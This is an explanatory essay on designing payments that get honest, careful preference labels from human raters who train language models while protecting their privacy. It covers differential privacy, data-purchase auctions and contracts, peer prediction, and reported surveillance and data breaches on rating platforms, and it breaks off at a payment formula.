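# Paying human raters for honest preference labels while protecting their privacy

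## What a payment to a preference rater has to achieve

Companies that build language models pay people to compare the models' answers. These people are called raters, though many papers call them annotators or labelers. A rater reads a prompt and two responses, then clicks on the one they think is better. That choice is a preference label. Developers need these labels because no program can reliably tell whether a piece of advice, a summary or a joke is good.

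A preference label is an opinion that a rater is paid to give. The rater may not have read the responses, may report something other than their own view, or may prefer to keep that view private. Mechanism design, a branch of economics, looks for rules and payments under which self-interested people reveal what they know. Since about 2011, economists and computer scientists have used it to design markets for private data. They measure a seller's loss of privacy with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much a published result can reveal about any one person. They had data such as medical records in mind, and whether their payment schemes would work for raters depends on what a payment to a rater has to achieve.

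### From a click to a score

*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) represents one record as a prompt x, two responses y₁ and y₂, and a label that is 1 if the rater prefers y₁ and 0 otherwise. Developers use many such records to train a reward model, which gives any response to a prompt a numerical score r. They then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses that score highly. A newer method, direct preference optimization, skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the labeled pairs, so it depends on the labels just as much.

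The usual link between scores and clicks is the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}$$

Only the gap between the two scores matters. If y₁ scores 2 and y₂ scores 1, the gap is 1 and the formula gives a probability of 0.73 that a rater chooses y₁. Training runs the formula backwards. If 73 of 100 raters choose y₁, the gap that best explains this is ln(73/27), or about 1. (A developer seldom has 100 labels on one pair. The reward model pools what it learns across similar pairs.)

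Liu and colleagues also model how careful the rater is. A careful rater chooses as the formula predicts, and a careless one flips a coin. Suppose 40 percent of the labels on this pair are coin flips. The share choosing y₁ drops to 0.6 × 0.73 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.64, and the fitted gap falls from 1 to 0.57, so the better response still scores higher, but by less. Buying more labels does not fix this, since ten thousand labels with the same rate of carelessness still give 0.57. If raters skip the reading mostly on long, technical prompts, the reward model will be worst at telling good answers from bad ones on those prompts.

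The share of careless labels is hard to estimate. Liu and colleagues cite several studies that put noise above 20 percent in many preference datasets. That figure doesn't measure the share of careless clicks, because even perfectly careful people in the example above choose the less popular response 27 times in 100.

### Pay, checks and records

Raters get much of this work through platforms rather than directly from the laboratory training the model. One of the largest platforms is Outlier, owned by the US company Scale AI. According to *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*, a complaint announcement by the European privacy group noyb, more than 900,000 freelancers work there on tasks such as writing prompts and ranking answers, for customers that include Meta, OpenAI and Google.

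Pay varies widely. *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026), from the commercial job board AITraining.jobs, lists a median advertised rate of $50 an hour on 5 December 2026 and a typical range of $35 to $150, based on 3,262 rates on 49 platforms. These rates cover all kinds of AI training work, not just comparing responses. For a typical kind of work open to US residents, the best-paying platform paid 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying one, according to the same site's *The AI Training Rate Card*. In law, medicine and finance, rates ranged from $24 to $300 an hour. Recruiters have offered attorneys as much as $400 an hour, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

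Advertised rates also leave out unpaid hours. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* reports that Outlier workers in five countries said the platform mostly does not pay for training and meetings. Counting that time, one worker in Portugal estimated their real pay at around $4 an hour, and one in the United States at less than $5. These two workers' estimates give only a rough idea of how differently raters may value an extra dollar or minute.

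Companies check raters' work mainly by having an expert review a sample of it, a method Liu and colleagues call the workhorse of the industry. Some add test questions with known answers, or compare raters with one another. Platforms also monitor the raters themselves. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is to teach AI to replace them"), a 2026 feature on the Chinese portal 凤凰网, follows a writer under the pseudonym Katya who took work from the platform Mercor. Before starting, Katya had to accept a background check and install monitoring software. Nobody said whose model the work was for, and managers spoke only of "the client".

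In October 2026 noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI under European data protection law. Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026) summarises a report by Reuters, which saw the complaints. Up to 19 trackers allegedly follow Outlier workers and record keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. DiPLab, a research collective in Paris, found that the resulting file could be turned into a video replay of a whole work session. Workers also send identity documents and face video to an outside verification firm. *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (Rijo, 2026) reports noyb's allegation that advertising pixels from TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook ran while people worked. Scale AI rejected the allegations the day after the filing. It said that it discloses its practices and that contributors agree to them,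 according to *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026). Popular AI added in early November that regulators had not established any wrongdoing.

In April 2026 Mercor confirmed a security breach that began with malicious code in LiteLLM, a widely used open-source program. Nolan (2026) reports in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that the hacking group Lapsus$ claimed to hold as much as four terabytes of data, and that its published samples included two videos that seemed to show contractors talking with Mercor's AI systems. Mercor did not answer specific questions about the group's claims. At least seven class actions followed within weeks, according to Bindley (2026) in *Workers sue $10 billion AI startup for collecting and exposing personal data*. Hausfeld, one of the law firms suing, alleges in *Mercor Data Breach*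 that the platform had gathered recorded interviews, facial biometrics, background-check files, tax and bank details, and screenshots from the monitoring software in one place. No court has tested this allegation. Even so, a rater deciding whether to take such work has to consider the risk to their personal data as well as the labeling.

### Four things a payment must secure

A payment first has to get people to participate, and those who accept should resemble the people whose judgment the developer wants. In *Selling Privacy at Auction*, one of the founding papers on markets for private data, Ghosh and Roth (2011) point out that a collector who offers everyone the same small incentive gets data only from people who value their privacy little, and that these people may be unrepresentative. A platform that demands face scans and screen recordings for $20 an hour filters its raters in the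 same way, intentionally or not.

Effort is the part that a flat fee fails to buy. Suppose a platform pays w for each label, whatever the label is. Careful reading takes four minutes, a random click takes five seconds, and the rater values a minute at 20 cents. With a fee of $1, careful work leaves the rater $1.00 − $0.80 = $0.20 ahead, and a random click leaves them $0.98 ahead. Raising the fee to $3 changes the two figures to $2.20 and $2.98. The gap stays at 78 cents because the fee appears on both sides and cancels out:

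$$(w - \text{cost of clicking}) - (w - \text{cost of reading}) = \text{cost of reading} - \text{cost of clicking} > 0$$

A rater who cares only about money and time does best by clicking at random, whatever the flat fee. An hourly wage removes the reward for speed but adds none for attention, since the rater can leave a pair open on the screen and think about something else. Keystroke logs and screenshots only partly solve this. They can show that somebody was at the desk but not whether they were paying attention, and they take away more of the rater's privacy.

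Many raters care about more than money and time. Katya, for example, liked the work. Liu and colleagues do not assume bad intentions, and attribute poor labels to exhaustion and lack of expertise. But their model also rests on the premise, which they do not measure, that unmonitored raters will label at random to save effort. A flat fee is a problem for the buyer because it pays a conscientious rater the same as one who clicks through carelessly, so the careless rater earns more per hour.

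To reward effort, the payment has to depend on what the rater reports, but such a payment can also reward dishonest reports. For the pair with a score gap of 1, suppose the platform pays a bonus whenever a label matches an expert's. Suppose too that the expert's taste is a random draw from the same population, so the expert chooses y₁ with probability 0.73. Raters who click randomly earn the bonus half the time. Raters who read carefully and report their own preference earn it 61 percent of the time (0.73² + 0.27²). Raters who read carefully, work out which response most people like and always report that one earn it 73 percent of the time. The bonus therefore rewards effort, but it also gives raters who prefer the less popular response a reason to misreport their preference.

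Ghosh and Roth avoid this difficulty by assuming that the data can be verified. Each seller holds one private fact, such as whether they have an embarrassing medical condition, that a hospital already knows or a blood test can confirm. A seller can refuse to sell the fact but cannot lie about it. No comparable record or test can confirm that a rater's preference label is honest.

Finally, the payment has to compensate raters for lost privacy. This is separate from getting them to participate, because signing up shows only that the offer as a whole was better than their alternatives. Katya, who was out of work and looking for somewhere to live, signed at once. A rater also can't put a price on the loss without knowing which company will receive the labels and how long it will keep them.

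These aims also conflict. Checking a rater's effort more closely usually requires collecting more data about the rater, and noise that hides a rater's labels also hides some of the evidence that the rater was paying attention.

### What is sensitive, and who might see it

Preference labels can reveal private information about the rater. In *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) give the example of investment advisers whose ratings of a model's recommendations may expose their strategies and appetite for risk. They treat only the labels as private and the prompts and responses as public, since prompts and responses usually come from existing datasets. This seems reasonable when raters only compare responses, but it does not cover raters who also write prompts or explain their choices in their own words.

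Labels can also give clues to things the rater was never asked about. One choice between two answers on abortion, or on how to observe Ramadan, reveals little about a person, but several hundred choices on such subjects could give a fair picture of their religion, politics or health.

The price a person asks for their private data can also be sensitive. Ghosh and Roth give the example of Alice, who demands much more for her medical data after visiting an oncologist, so her higher price reveals something about her health. Similarly, a rater who accepts the standard fee for cooking questions but wants ten times as much for questions about asylum law reveals something about themselves before labelling any pairs.

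A rater's privacy depends a good deal on who receives the labels. Stanford's textbook chapter *Aggregation* describes Helen Nissenbaum's idea of contextual integrity, which holds that privacy depends on whether information flows according to the norms of its setting. Those norms cover who sends the information, whom it concerns, who receives it, what kind of information it is and the terms on which it is shared. For example, a heart rate may go to a running coach but not to an advertising network. Preference labels have at least four possible recipients.

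The platform normally sees every label next to the rater's name, so a rater who wants to hide labels from it has to scramble them before sending them. One method is randomized response, which flips each label with a known probability. The laboratory may receive labels without names, and the platform can then add the protection if raters trust it. Other raters see no labels directly, but a rater whose pay depends on agreement with a colleague can infer something about the colleague's answers from that pay. Users of the finished model see only its responses, and noise added during training can limit what those responses reveal. None of these protections would have kept safe the recorded interviews or bank details stolen from Mercor, because they limit only what the results of calculations on the labels reveal.

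### Honesty, participation and privacy as definitions

Economists call what a person privately knows about themselves their type. A rater's type might include which response they prefer, a political opinion and a price for privacy. A payment rule is Bayesian incentive compatible if honesty maximizes each person's expected payoff, provided that the others are honest and that everybody holds correct beliefs about how types are distributed:

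$$E[\text{payoff from an honest report} \mid \text{type}] \;\ge\; E[\text{payoff from any other report} \mid \text{type}]$$

The inequality has to hold for every type. The expert bonus above fails for anyone who prefers y₂ and knows that most people prefer y₁, because honesty earns that rater the bonus 27 percent of the time and lying earns it 73 percent of the time. If raters instead have no idea which response is popular, and each takes their own preference as a clue to what others like, a rater who prefers y₂ correctly believes that the expert will prefer y₂ with probability 0.7. Honesty then earns the bonus 70 percent of the time and lying 30 percent, for both kinds of rater. Whether the same bonus works therefore depends on what raters believe, which is the weak point of every Bayesian guarantee. Ghosh and Roth use a stronger condition, dominant-strategy truthfulness, under which honesty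 is best whatever the others do and whatever anyone believes. They can achieve this partly because their sellers can lie only about their price.

A scheme is individually rational if an honest participant ends up at least as well off as they would be by not taking part. Suppose a label costs a rater 50 cents in time and lost privacy, and the scheme pays either nothing or $2 with equal probability. The expected payment is $1, so the scheme is individually rational in expectation. Ghosh and Roth require it to be individually rational in every outcome, which it is not, because the rater loses 50 cents half the time. The difference hardly matters over a thousand labels if the payments are independent, but it matters more to a rater who quits after ten.

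Differential privacy compares two datasets, D and D′, that differ only in one person's data. A randomized procedure A is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

$$\Pr[A(D)\in S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D')\in S]$$

Suppose a laboratory publishes a noisy count of how many raters preferred the answer that favours stricter gun laws. If one particular rater had chosen the other answer, the count would have a 40 percent chance of exceeding 500. With ε = 0.1, that rater's actual choice can only move the probability to somewhere between 36 and 44 percent. With ε = 1, it could raise the probability as high as 78 percent. A smaller ε therefore gives more privacy, and how well a system protects raters depends mostly on the ε it uses. The Stanford chapter warns that some systems advertise differential privacy with settings too weak to protect anyone much.

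A laboratory can apply the privacy definition to each label or to everything one person contributes. Zhang and colleagues argue that only the second suits rating, where each person gives many labels. The ε values add up across labels, so a rater who gives 500 labels at ε = 0.01 each has a guarantee of only ε = 5 for the whole set. At that level, the rater's labels could change the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to e⁵, or about 148.

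### Why a privacy cost is ε times v

To pay for lost privacy, a scheme needs a cost in money. Most of the literature uses εv, where v is the amount a person needs per unit of ε. Ghosh and Roth give a reason for this form. After the laboratory publishes a result, various things may happen to the rater: a nuisance call, a refused insurance policy, or most likely nothing. Whatever others do with a differentially private result, they cannot undo the guarantee, so the use of the rater's data changes the probability of each of these futures by a factor of at most e^ε. Let U be the value the rater expects from the future if nobody uses the data. Then the expected value with the data in use lies between e^(−ε)U and e^εU (as long as no single future has a negative value), and the change is at most

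$$(e^{\varepsilon}-1)\,U \;\approx\; \varepsilon U \quad\text{for small } \varepsilon$$

Setting v = U gives the linear cost, εv. The rater's payoff is then the payment minus εv, before subtracting the cost of time and effort. At v = $50 and ε = 0.1, the linear cost is $5.00 and the exact bound is $5.26.

The derivation gives a very pessimistic worst case. Someone who values their whole future at $500,000 would have to ask $5,000 for a use of their data at ε = 0.01, which no rating platform is going to pay. In practice, the schemes treat v as whatever number the person would actually insist on, and experiments are needed to find out whether people have a stable number of this kind. The main results in Ghosh and Roth also hold for costs that aren't linear in ε, such as vε², as long as a person with a higher v has a higher cost at every ε.

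The approximation also holds only for small ε, and Ghosh and Roth consider only values below 1. The rater with 500 labels at ε = 0.01 each has a total ε of 5, for which the linear formula gives a cost of 5v and the exact bound is about 147v. A buyer who means to pay raters εv therefore has to keep the total ε for each person's labels small, or accept that the linear formula is a guess about how people feel about losing privacy.

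## A contract that buys data without asking for anyone's price

A buyer who wants to pay people for lost privacy could ask each of them for a price and buy from those who ask least. Ghosh and Roth designed an auction that does this for a single yes-or-no fact about each person. They then proved that no such auction can work if the price a person asks reveals information about the fact. Fleischer and Lyu (2012), in *Approximately Optimal Auctions for Selling Privacy when Costs are Correlated with Data*, avoided this problem with a contract that doesn't require anyone to name a price. A rating platform could use it to choose some of its raters, but not to buy their labels.

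### What an auction gives away

Suppose a buyer wants to know how many of 1,000 patients have an embarrassing condition, and the patients can lie only about v, their price per unit of ε. Ghosh and Roth first show that, with n patients, the buyer must buy at least 1/(αn) units of ε from at least (1 − α)n of them to get an estimate within αn/4 of the truth at least two times in three. Drawing a small random sample doesn't avoid this, because everyone who could have been sampled loses some privacy.

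In the auction, the buyer collects all 1,000 values of v, sorts them, and buys 0.01 units from each of the 900 people with the lowest values. The estimate is the number of those 900 who have the condition, plus 50 for the 100 people left out, plus Laplace noise with a scale of 100, which is a random number that is equally likely to be positive or negative and has an average size of 100. The estimate is within about 160 of the true count at least two-thirds of the time. Each of the 900 receives what the 901st person would have needed. If that person's v is $200, each seller gets 0.01 × $200 = $2 and the buyer spends $1,800. Sellers gain nothing by exaggerating v, because a seller's own bid never sets that seller's payment, and a higher bid either changes nothing or loses a sale that was worth making.

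The auction protects the patients' records but not their bids. *Privacy and Mechanism Design* (2013), a survey of the field, points out that if the bids fall into a low cluster and a high cluster, the buyer may learn something about how common the condition is before buying any data. The 100 people who asked for the most are worst off, because the buyer can guess why their bids were so high but pays them nothing.

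Ghosh and Roth showed that no auction that produces a useful estimate can also compensate people for what their bids reveal, as long as some people might put an arbitrarily high price on privacy. Any useful estimate needs values of ε that add up to at least ln(4/3), or about 0.29, across all the sellers. If everyone's v is at least $1 million, the total bill is therefore at least about $288,000. But the bill depends on the bids, so it has to be differentially private too, which means a bill that is impossible under one set of bids must be impossible under all of them. A bill below $288,000 is then impossible even when everyone's v is $1. The same argument works for any higher figure, so no finite bill is large enough.

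Fleischer and Lyu's proof of a similar result shows why sellers would overbid. Suppose the buyer reads every bid, ε is 0.5, and an honest seller with a v of $10 receives $8 on average. Since a bid reveals something about the data, the buyer has to compensate everyone whose bid it reads. That includes anyone with a v of $40, who needs at least 0.5 × $40 = $20. The seller with a v of $10 can therefore bid $40 and collect at least $20 instead of $8. Paying more for honest bids only raises the bid at which lying becomes profitable. If an honest bid earns P and the buyer reads it with probability x, any bid above P/(εx) must earn more than P, and with no limit on v there is always such a bid. The buyer can't avoid the high bids either, because it has to decide whether to read a bid before knowing what it is.

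A cap on bids would stop the exaggeration. But as Ghosh and Roth note, people who value their privacy above the cap would then stay away, bringing back the sampling bias the auction was meant to remove.

Other papers avoid the result by relaxing different assumptions. *Take it or Leave it* (Ligett and Roth, 2012) has a surveyor stop random passers-by and make take-it-or-leave-it offers that rise over time. The surveyor pays nothing to people who refuse, even though a refusal can reveal something about them. *Redrawing the Boundaries on Purchasing Data from Privacy-Sensitive Individuals* (Nissim, Vadhan and Xiao, 2014) assumes that one answer is clearly the sensitive one, such as having a disease, and that people mind revealing a high price only because it points to that answer.

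### The contract, step by step

Fleischer and Lyu keep the promise to compensate everyone who reveals anything. In exchange, they assume that the buyer knows a good deal about privacy costs. People come in types, such as having the condition or not. For each type j, everybody knows the distribution F_j of privacy costs, where F_j(t) is the share of type-j people whose v is at most t. The buyer does not know who belongs to which type or how many people of each type there are, and wants to estimate n₁, the number of people of type 1. A person's type is verifiable, but the buyer needs permission to look. The scheme then runs as follows:

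1. The buyer picks an acceptance rate q, such as 0.8.
2. For each type j, the buyer finds the threshold t_j at which F_j(t_j) = q.
3. Everyone gets the same written offer: if your record shows type j, you will receive ε·t_j on average.
4. Each person accepts or refuses, and the buyer opens the records only of those who accept.
5. The buyer counts the type-1 people among them, m, adds Laplace noise with scale 1/ε, and divides by q. If the result is below zero or above n, the buyer reports zero or n instead.
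6. Each person who accepted receives ε·t_j plus Laplace noise. People who refused receive nothing.

In symbols, the estimate before the correction for impossible values and the payment to a type-j person who accepts are

$$s=\frac{m+\mathrm{Lap}(1/\varepsilon)}{q},\qquad p=\varepsilon t_j+\mathrm{Lap}(\gamma),\qquad \gamma=\max_j t_j-\min_j t_j$$

where Lap(b) stands for Laplace noise with scale b.

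The thresholds make every type equally likely to accept, so the decision carries no information about type. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{type } j\mid \text{accepts})=\frac{q\cdot P(\text{type } j)}{q}=P(\text{type } j)$$

The same holds for a refusal, with 1 − q in place of q. A buyer who thought there was a 30 percent chance that a person had the condition still thinks so after that person refuses. The buyer has learned nothing about the person's type, so no payment is owed. When a person accepts, the buyer learns their type and pays for it. Fleischer and Lyu call this property perfect data privacy.

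Sometimes many people have the same cost, so no single threshold gives an acceptance rate of exactly q. If 70 percent of a type would accept at a threshold of $5 and 90 percent at $10, the buyer can toss a coin for each person to choose which threshold to offer, and 80 percent will accept on average.

A type-j person expects to gain ε(t_j − v) by accepting and gains nothing by refusing, so accepting is worthwhile exactly when v is at most t_j. People can't exaggerate their prices because they never state them. Taking part is individually rational, but only in expectation.

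The scheme is called Bayesian incentive compatible because beliefs enter through the privacy cost, even though a person's payment does not depend on what anyone else does. That cost is εv only if the scheme is ε-differentially private, and Fleischer and Lyu's proof of that assumes that everyone's v comes from the stated distributions. They acknowledge that most schemes of this kind become meaningless when the common belief is false.

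Laplace noise protects both the estimate and each person's payment. One person can change the count m by at most 1, so noise with scale 1/ε is enough to hide their effect on it. Two types' expected payments differ by at most εγ, and noise with scale γ hides that difference to the same degree. Fleischer and Lyu prove these guarantees separately. Because privacy losses add up, an outsider who saw both the estimate and a particular person's payment could learn up to 2ε about that person, and a person who expected this would want a higher payment.

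At least two times in three, the estimate's error is smaller than

$$\sqrt{3\left(\frac{n_1(1-q)}{q}+\frac{2}{\varepsilon^2q^2}\right)}$$

The first term comes from the people who refuse, and the second from the noise.

### A worked example

Take 1,000 people, with q = 0.8 and ε = 0.5. Within each type, privacy costs are spread evenly over a range.

| | Type 1 | Type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 300 | 700 |
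| Range of v | $0 to $10 | $0 to $40 |
| Threshold t | $8 | $32 |
| Expected payment | $4 | $16 |
| Expected acceptances | 240 | 560 |
| Chance that someone who accepts owes money | 42% | 26% |

The buyer expects 240 type-1 people among those who accept, and dividing by 0.8 gives 300, the correct count. The error bound is √(3 × (75 + 12.5)), or about 16 people, and the expected bill is 240 × $4 + 560 × $16 = $9,920.

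A flat fee does much worse. If the buyer offered everyone $4, the same 240 type-1 people would accept, but only 140 of the 700 type-2 people would. The sample would be 63 percent type 1, compared with 30 percent of the population, so accepting would be a strong hint about a person's type.

Most of the error in the example comes from refusals rather than privacy noise, so the buyer can reduce it by paying more. Raising q to 0.992 lowers the bound from 16 people to about 6 and increases the bill to about $15,250. Fleischer and Lyu's main theorem gives an error of order 1/ε whatever the size of the population, but only if the buyer pushes q towards 1 as the population grows. They also show that, as long as no one's cost is negative, the contract never costs more than about twice as much as the cheapest honest auction that pays one price within each type. That benchmark is demanding because it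 assumes a buyer who already knows everybody's type and has no duty to protect it.

### People who end up owing money

The last row of the table shows a serious practical problem. The thresholds are $24 apart, so the payment noise has a scale of 24, while a type-1 person's expected payment is only $4. That person has a ½e^(−4/24), or 42 percent, chance of owing money, and those who owe money owe $24 on average. Fleischer and Lyu's guarantee allows this because it covers only expected payments, whereas Ghosh and Roth's stricter condition requires that nobody lose money in any outcome.

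Buying less privacy from each person increases the share who would owe money, because expected payments shrink in proportion to ε while the scale of the noise stays at γ. At ε = 0.1, type-1 people expect 80 cents, and 48 percent of those who accept would owe money.

*Incentivizing Truthful Data Contributions in a Marketplace for Mean Estimation* (2025) still allows such debts. Contributors can end up paying the broker, although the expected payment to a contributor is never negative. This might suit hospitals trading data, but a rating platform seems unlikely to bill its raters.

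Whenever a rater would owe money, the buyer could forgive the debt and pay zero instead. In the example, this raises the average payment from $4 to about $14 for type 1 and from $16 to about $22 for type 2. Everyone would then accept, and the total cost would be about $19,800, twice the original. Splitting the money into many small payments would average out the randomness in what each rater receives, but a snooper could average it out too. After 100 separate payments at ε = 0.5 each, the total privacy loss is ε = 50, and the average payment plainly reveals the rater's type.

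A better option is to keep each person's payment secret and leave out the noise, so that the buyer could pay exactly $4 or $16. Nissim and colleagues assume that outsiders cannot see what each person receives. Ghosh, Ligett and colleagues (2014) make the same assumption in *Buying Private Data without Verification*. They remark that almost nothing can protect someone whose own payment is visible, since the payment shows that their price was lower. Secret payments seem the only sensible version for a rating platform, though they make payroll records as sensitive as the data.

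### When the assumed costs are wrong

The contract depends on accurate cost distributions F_j. Suppose type-1 costs really run from $0 to $20 rather than $0 to $10. The buyer still offers type-1 people $4 on average, but only 40 percent of them accept instead of the expected 80 percent. That gives about 120 acceptances, so the buyer estimates 120 / 0.8 = 150 people instead of 300, an error far larger than the bound of 16.

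Privacy fails at the same time. Type 1 people make up 18 percent of the 680 who accept and 56 percent of the 320 who refuse. Someone who refuses therefore raises the buyer's estimate that they are type 1 from 30 to 56 percent, and gets nothing in return. As Ghosh and colleagues point out, the contract's privacy and truthfulness guarantees both depend on accurate priors.

The buyer would get some warning, since 680 acceptances is well short of the expected 800, but the total doesn't show which assumption is wrong. The buyer sees acceptances from 120 people of type 1 and 560 of type 2. Those counts could come from 300 type-1 people who accept 40 percent of the time. They fit equally well with 150 type-1 people who accept 80 percent of the time and 850 type-2 people with higher costs than expected. If type-2 costs were lower than assumed, the two errors could cancel and produce about 800 acceptances.

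An error of a factor of two is quite plausible. Lin and Strulov-Shlain (2023), in *Choice Architecture, Privacy Valuations, and Selection Bias in Consumer Data*, asked 5,028 Facebook users what they would accept for sharing different parts of their data. People shown prices from $0 to $50 gave valuations 37 to 53 percent lower than people shown prices from $50 to $100. A platform that measured F_j with one form and made its offers with another could easily be wrong by as much as the example assumes. The errors would also differ between types, because younger, poorer and less educated people gave lower valuations and were more easily swayed by how the question was asked.

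The low price list also increased, from 15.5 to 21.2 percent, the share of people who gave extremely high valuations or said they would not share at any price. If 21 percent of a group hold out, no affordable threshold gives an acceptance rate of 0.8. These prices were for handing over data outright rather than per unit of ε, so they may overstate the problem. Still, they give little reason to think F_j is a stable quantity that a buyer can look up.

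The buyer could try to learn the distributions first. Chen, Immorlica and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Data Acquisition for Statistical Estimation*, suggest using past surveys or setting aside part of the budget for this, but they need only the overall distribution of costs, not a separate one for each type. To estimate F_j, a pilot study has to collect each person's type and price, including those of people who would refuse to sell. Fleischer and Lyu designed the contract to avoid asking for this information.

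Chen and colleagues' method requires less knowledge but gives up some privacy. In one of their examples, a health agency wants to know a population's average weight, and half the people have a cost of $0, a quarter $4 and a quarter $8. The agency offers a choice between being weighed for $7.20 and an 80 percent chance of being weighed for $8. Only people with a cost of $8 take the second option. The agency multiplies their weights by 1/0.8 to make up for those it did not weigh, so its estimate is correct on average, however cost and weight are related. But choosing the second option reveals that a person's cost is $8, and with it something about their weight. *Prior-free Data Acquisition for Accurate Statistical Estimation* (Chen and Zheng, 2018) describes a method that needs no prior knowledge of costs, as long as people arrive in random order.

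Schemes that protect prices without knowing F_j tend to be expensive. Ligett and Roth's surveyor raises the offer from one batch of people to the next until nearly everyone in a batch accepts. To keep the error within 10 percentage points, about 99 percent must accept. If a fifth of people demand extreme sums, the offer has to rise very high.

Nissim and colleagues pay everyone below a certain price the same amount and record everyone else as having the less sensitive answer, without looking at their data. Suppose type 2 is the sensitive type in the worked example and the buyer has $10 per person. At ε = 0.5, their rule covers people with a v of up to $10. That includes all of type 1 but only 175 of the 700 people of type 2, so the estimate for type 2 would be about 175. Covering everyone would take $40 per person, or $40,000 in all, about four times what the contract costs when the buyer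 knows F_j. Their approach also suits medical data better than opinions. Having HIV is clearly more sensitive than not having it, but which of two answers about abortion is risky to prefer depends on where the rater lives and who finds out.

Even correct distributions of v might not be enough. Nissim and colleagues argue that εv is best treated as an upper limit on what a person loses, since the real loss depends on what others already know and on everyone else's data. If people of one type feel they lose much less than εv, more of them will accept than the buyer planned, and accepting will again reveal something about a person's type.

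### Using the contract to recruit raters

A platform could apply the contract to a checkable fact about its raters. Suppose a developer is training a model to answer questions about mental health and wants the share of people with a psychiatric diagnosis to be the same on its panel as among the platform's users. A single fee would probably attract too few of them. Under the contract, every user sees the same offer, which has one expected payment for people whose clinic confirms a diagnosis and another for everyone else. If the platform has the cost distributions right, the panel will have the share the developer wants, and no one can infer anything about a user's health from a refusal.

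The contract is useful only for facts that are both sensitive and checkable, and there aren't many of these. For facts that aren't sensitive, such as a law degree or fluency in Portuguese, the platform can ask raters directly, set a quota for each group and pay each group its own rate. Religion, sexuality and political opinion are sensitive, but a platform has no good way to check them. That leaves facts such as diagnoses, immigration status and criminal records. Setting pay by health status would raise questions under discrimination law in many countries.

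Within each type, the contract still selects the people who care least about privacy. This did not matter to Fleischer and Lyu, who only wanted to count types, but it matters to a developer, who wants the panel's opinions. Suppose the fifth of people with a diagnosis who care most about privacy all prefer response y₂, perhaps because y₁ suggests telling one's employer, while the other four-fifths are evenly split. Then 60 percent of all people with a diagnosis prefer y₂, but only 50 percent of those who accept at q = 0.8 do. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the true score gap is ln(60/40), or about 0.4, but the gap estimated from the panel's labels would be zero. Raising q reduces this bias but requires paying raters more.

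The platform also has to pay raters for their time, and raters differ in what they could earn elsewhere. It would therefore need to know the distribution of each type's total asking price, for privacy and work together. Ligett and Roth say that their model can include costs such as time or a dislike of talking to strangers, and the contract should be able to as well. But a lawyer's hourly rate is likely to be much larger than any difference in privacy costs, so a small error in estimating wages could undo the balance between types.

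The platform now has a balanced panel and has paid its members fairly for revealing one fact about themselves, but it has not yet given them any reason to read the responses.

### Using it to buy labels

The other possibility is to treat the label itself as the data. Type 1 then means preferring response y₁, and type 2 means preferring y₂. If raters are more reluctant to be seen endorsing y₂, then with the numbers from the worked example, the contract offers on average $4 for a label that favours y₁ and $16 for one that favours y₂.

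Because the platform cannot check the label, a rater who prefers y₁ can earn $12 more by clicking y₂. All 300 such raters would find that worthwhile, since even the most private of them loses only 0.5 × $10 = $5. The 560 raters who prefer y₂ would also click it, so the platform would receive 860 labels, all for y₂. It would conclude that nobody prefers y₁, when 30 percent of raters do.

Paying the same for both labels removes the reason to lie, but it also removes the contract's main feature. A flat $4 brings back the panel that is 63 percent type 1. A flat $20 persuades all 1,000 raters but costs $20,000, about twice as much as the contract. For most pairs, such as two recipes for lentil soup, privacy costs are unrelated to which response a rater prefers. The thresholds are then equal, γ is zero, the payment noise disappears, and the contract becomes an ordinary flat fee that doesn't reward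 raters for reading the responses.

Ligett and Roth offer a partial solution for data that nobody can check. Their surveyor pays the same amount for any answer, and a single answer barely affects a differentially private result, so a participant gains very little by either lying or telling the truth. This may be enough to keep someone honest if they already know the answer and have no reason to hide it. But a rater has to spend four minutes finding out which response they prefer, and the tiny gain from honesty will not justify that effort.

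Another difference is that Fleischer and Lyu's participants know their type when they see the contract, whereas a rater normally agrees to a task before reading the responses, and so before having a preference to protect. The platform could let raters read the pair first and then decide whether to sell their label, but those who refused would not be paid for the reading.

The assumption that data is verifiable has long persisted in this literature. A decade after the contract, *Optimal and Differentially Private Data Acquisition* (2022) still assumes that people can misstate how much they value privacy but cannot alter their data. Ghosh and colleagues had dropped the assumption in 2014 and made each person's payment depend on what other participants report.

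## Paying for private answers that nobody can check

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) introduced the idea of paying people according to what others report. The method, called peer prediction, was meant for uses such as product reviews and academic refereeing. Ten years later, Ghosh and colleagues added noise to it so that the published result and the payments reveal little about anyone's answer. Their version could work for a single question put to thousands of people, but it fits a rating platform badly because only a few people label each of the many thousands of pairs.

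### Turning a report into a forecast

Suppose there are two equally common kinds of response pair, one where 85 percent of raters prefer y₁ and one where 45 percent do. (The numbers come from Miller and colleagues, who use them in an example about products.) A rater can't tell which kind they are seeing, but their own preference is a clue. Before reading the pair, they should expect another rater to prefer y₁ with probability 0.65. If they read it and prefer y₁, they should raise this to 0.71, and if they prefer y₂, they should lower it to 0.54.

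A bonus for agreement fails here. Even raters who prefer y₂ think that the next person is more likely to prefer y₁, so everyone reports y₁. Peer prediction instead pays for the forecast that a report implies:

1. For each pair, the platform works out two forecasts, p₁ = 0.71 and p₀ = 0.54. These are the chances that another rater prefers y₁, given that the first rater prefers y₁ or y₂.
2. The rater reports a label.
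3. The platform converts the label into the matching forecast, q.
4. The platform picks another rater at random and pays the first one according to how well q predicted the other's report.

The last step needs a strictly proper scoring rule, which is a payment formula under which forecasters do best by stating the probability they really believe. The Brier rule is a common choice. Let I be 1 if the other rater reports y₁ and 0 if they report y₂. The payment is then

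$$B(I,q)=1-2(I-q)^2$$

With payments in dollars, the four possible results are:

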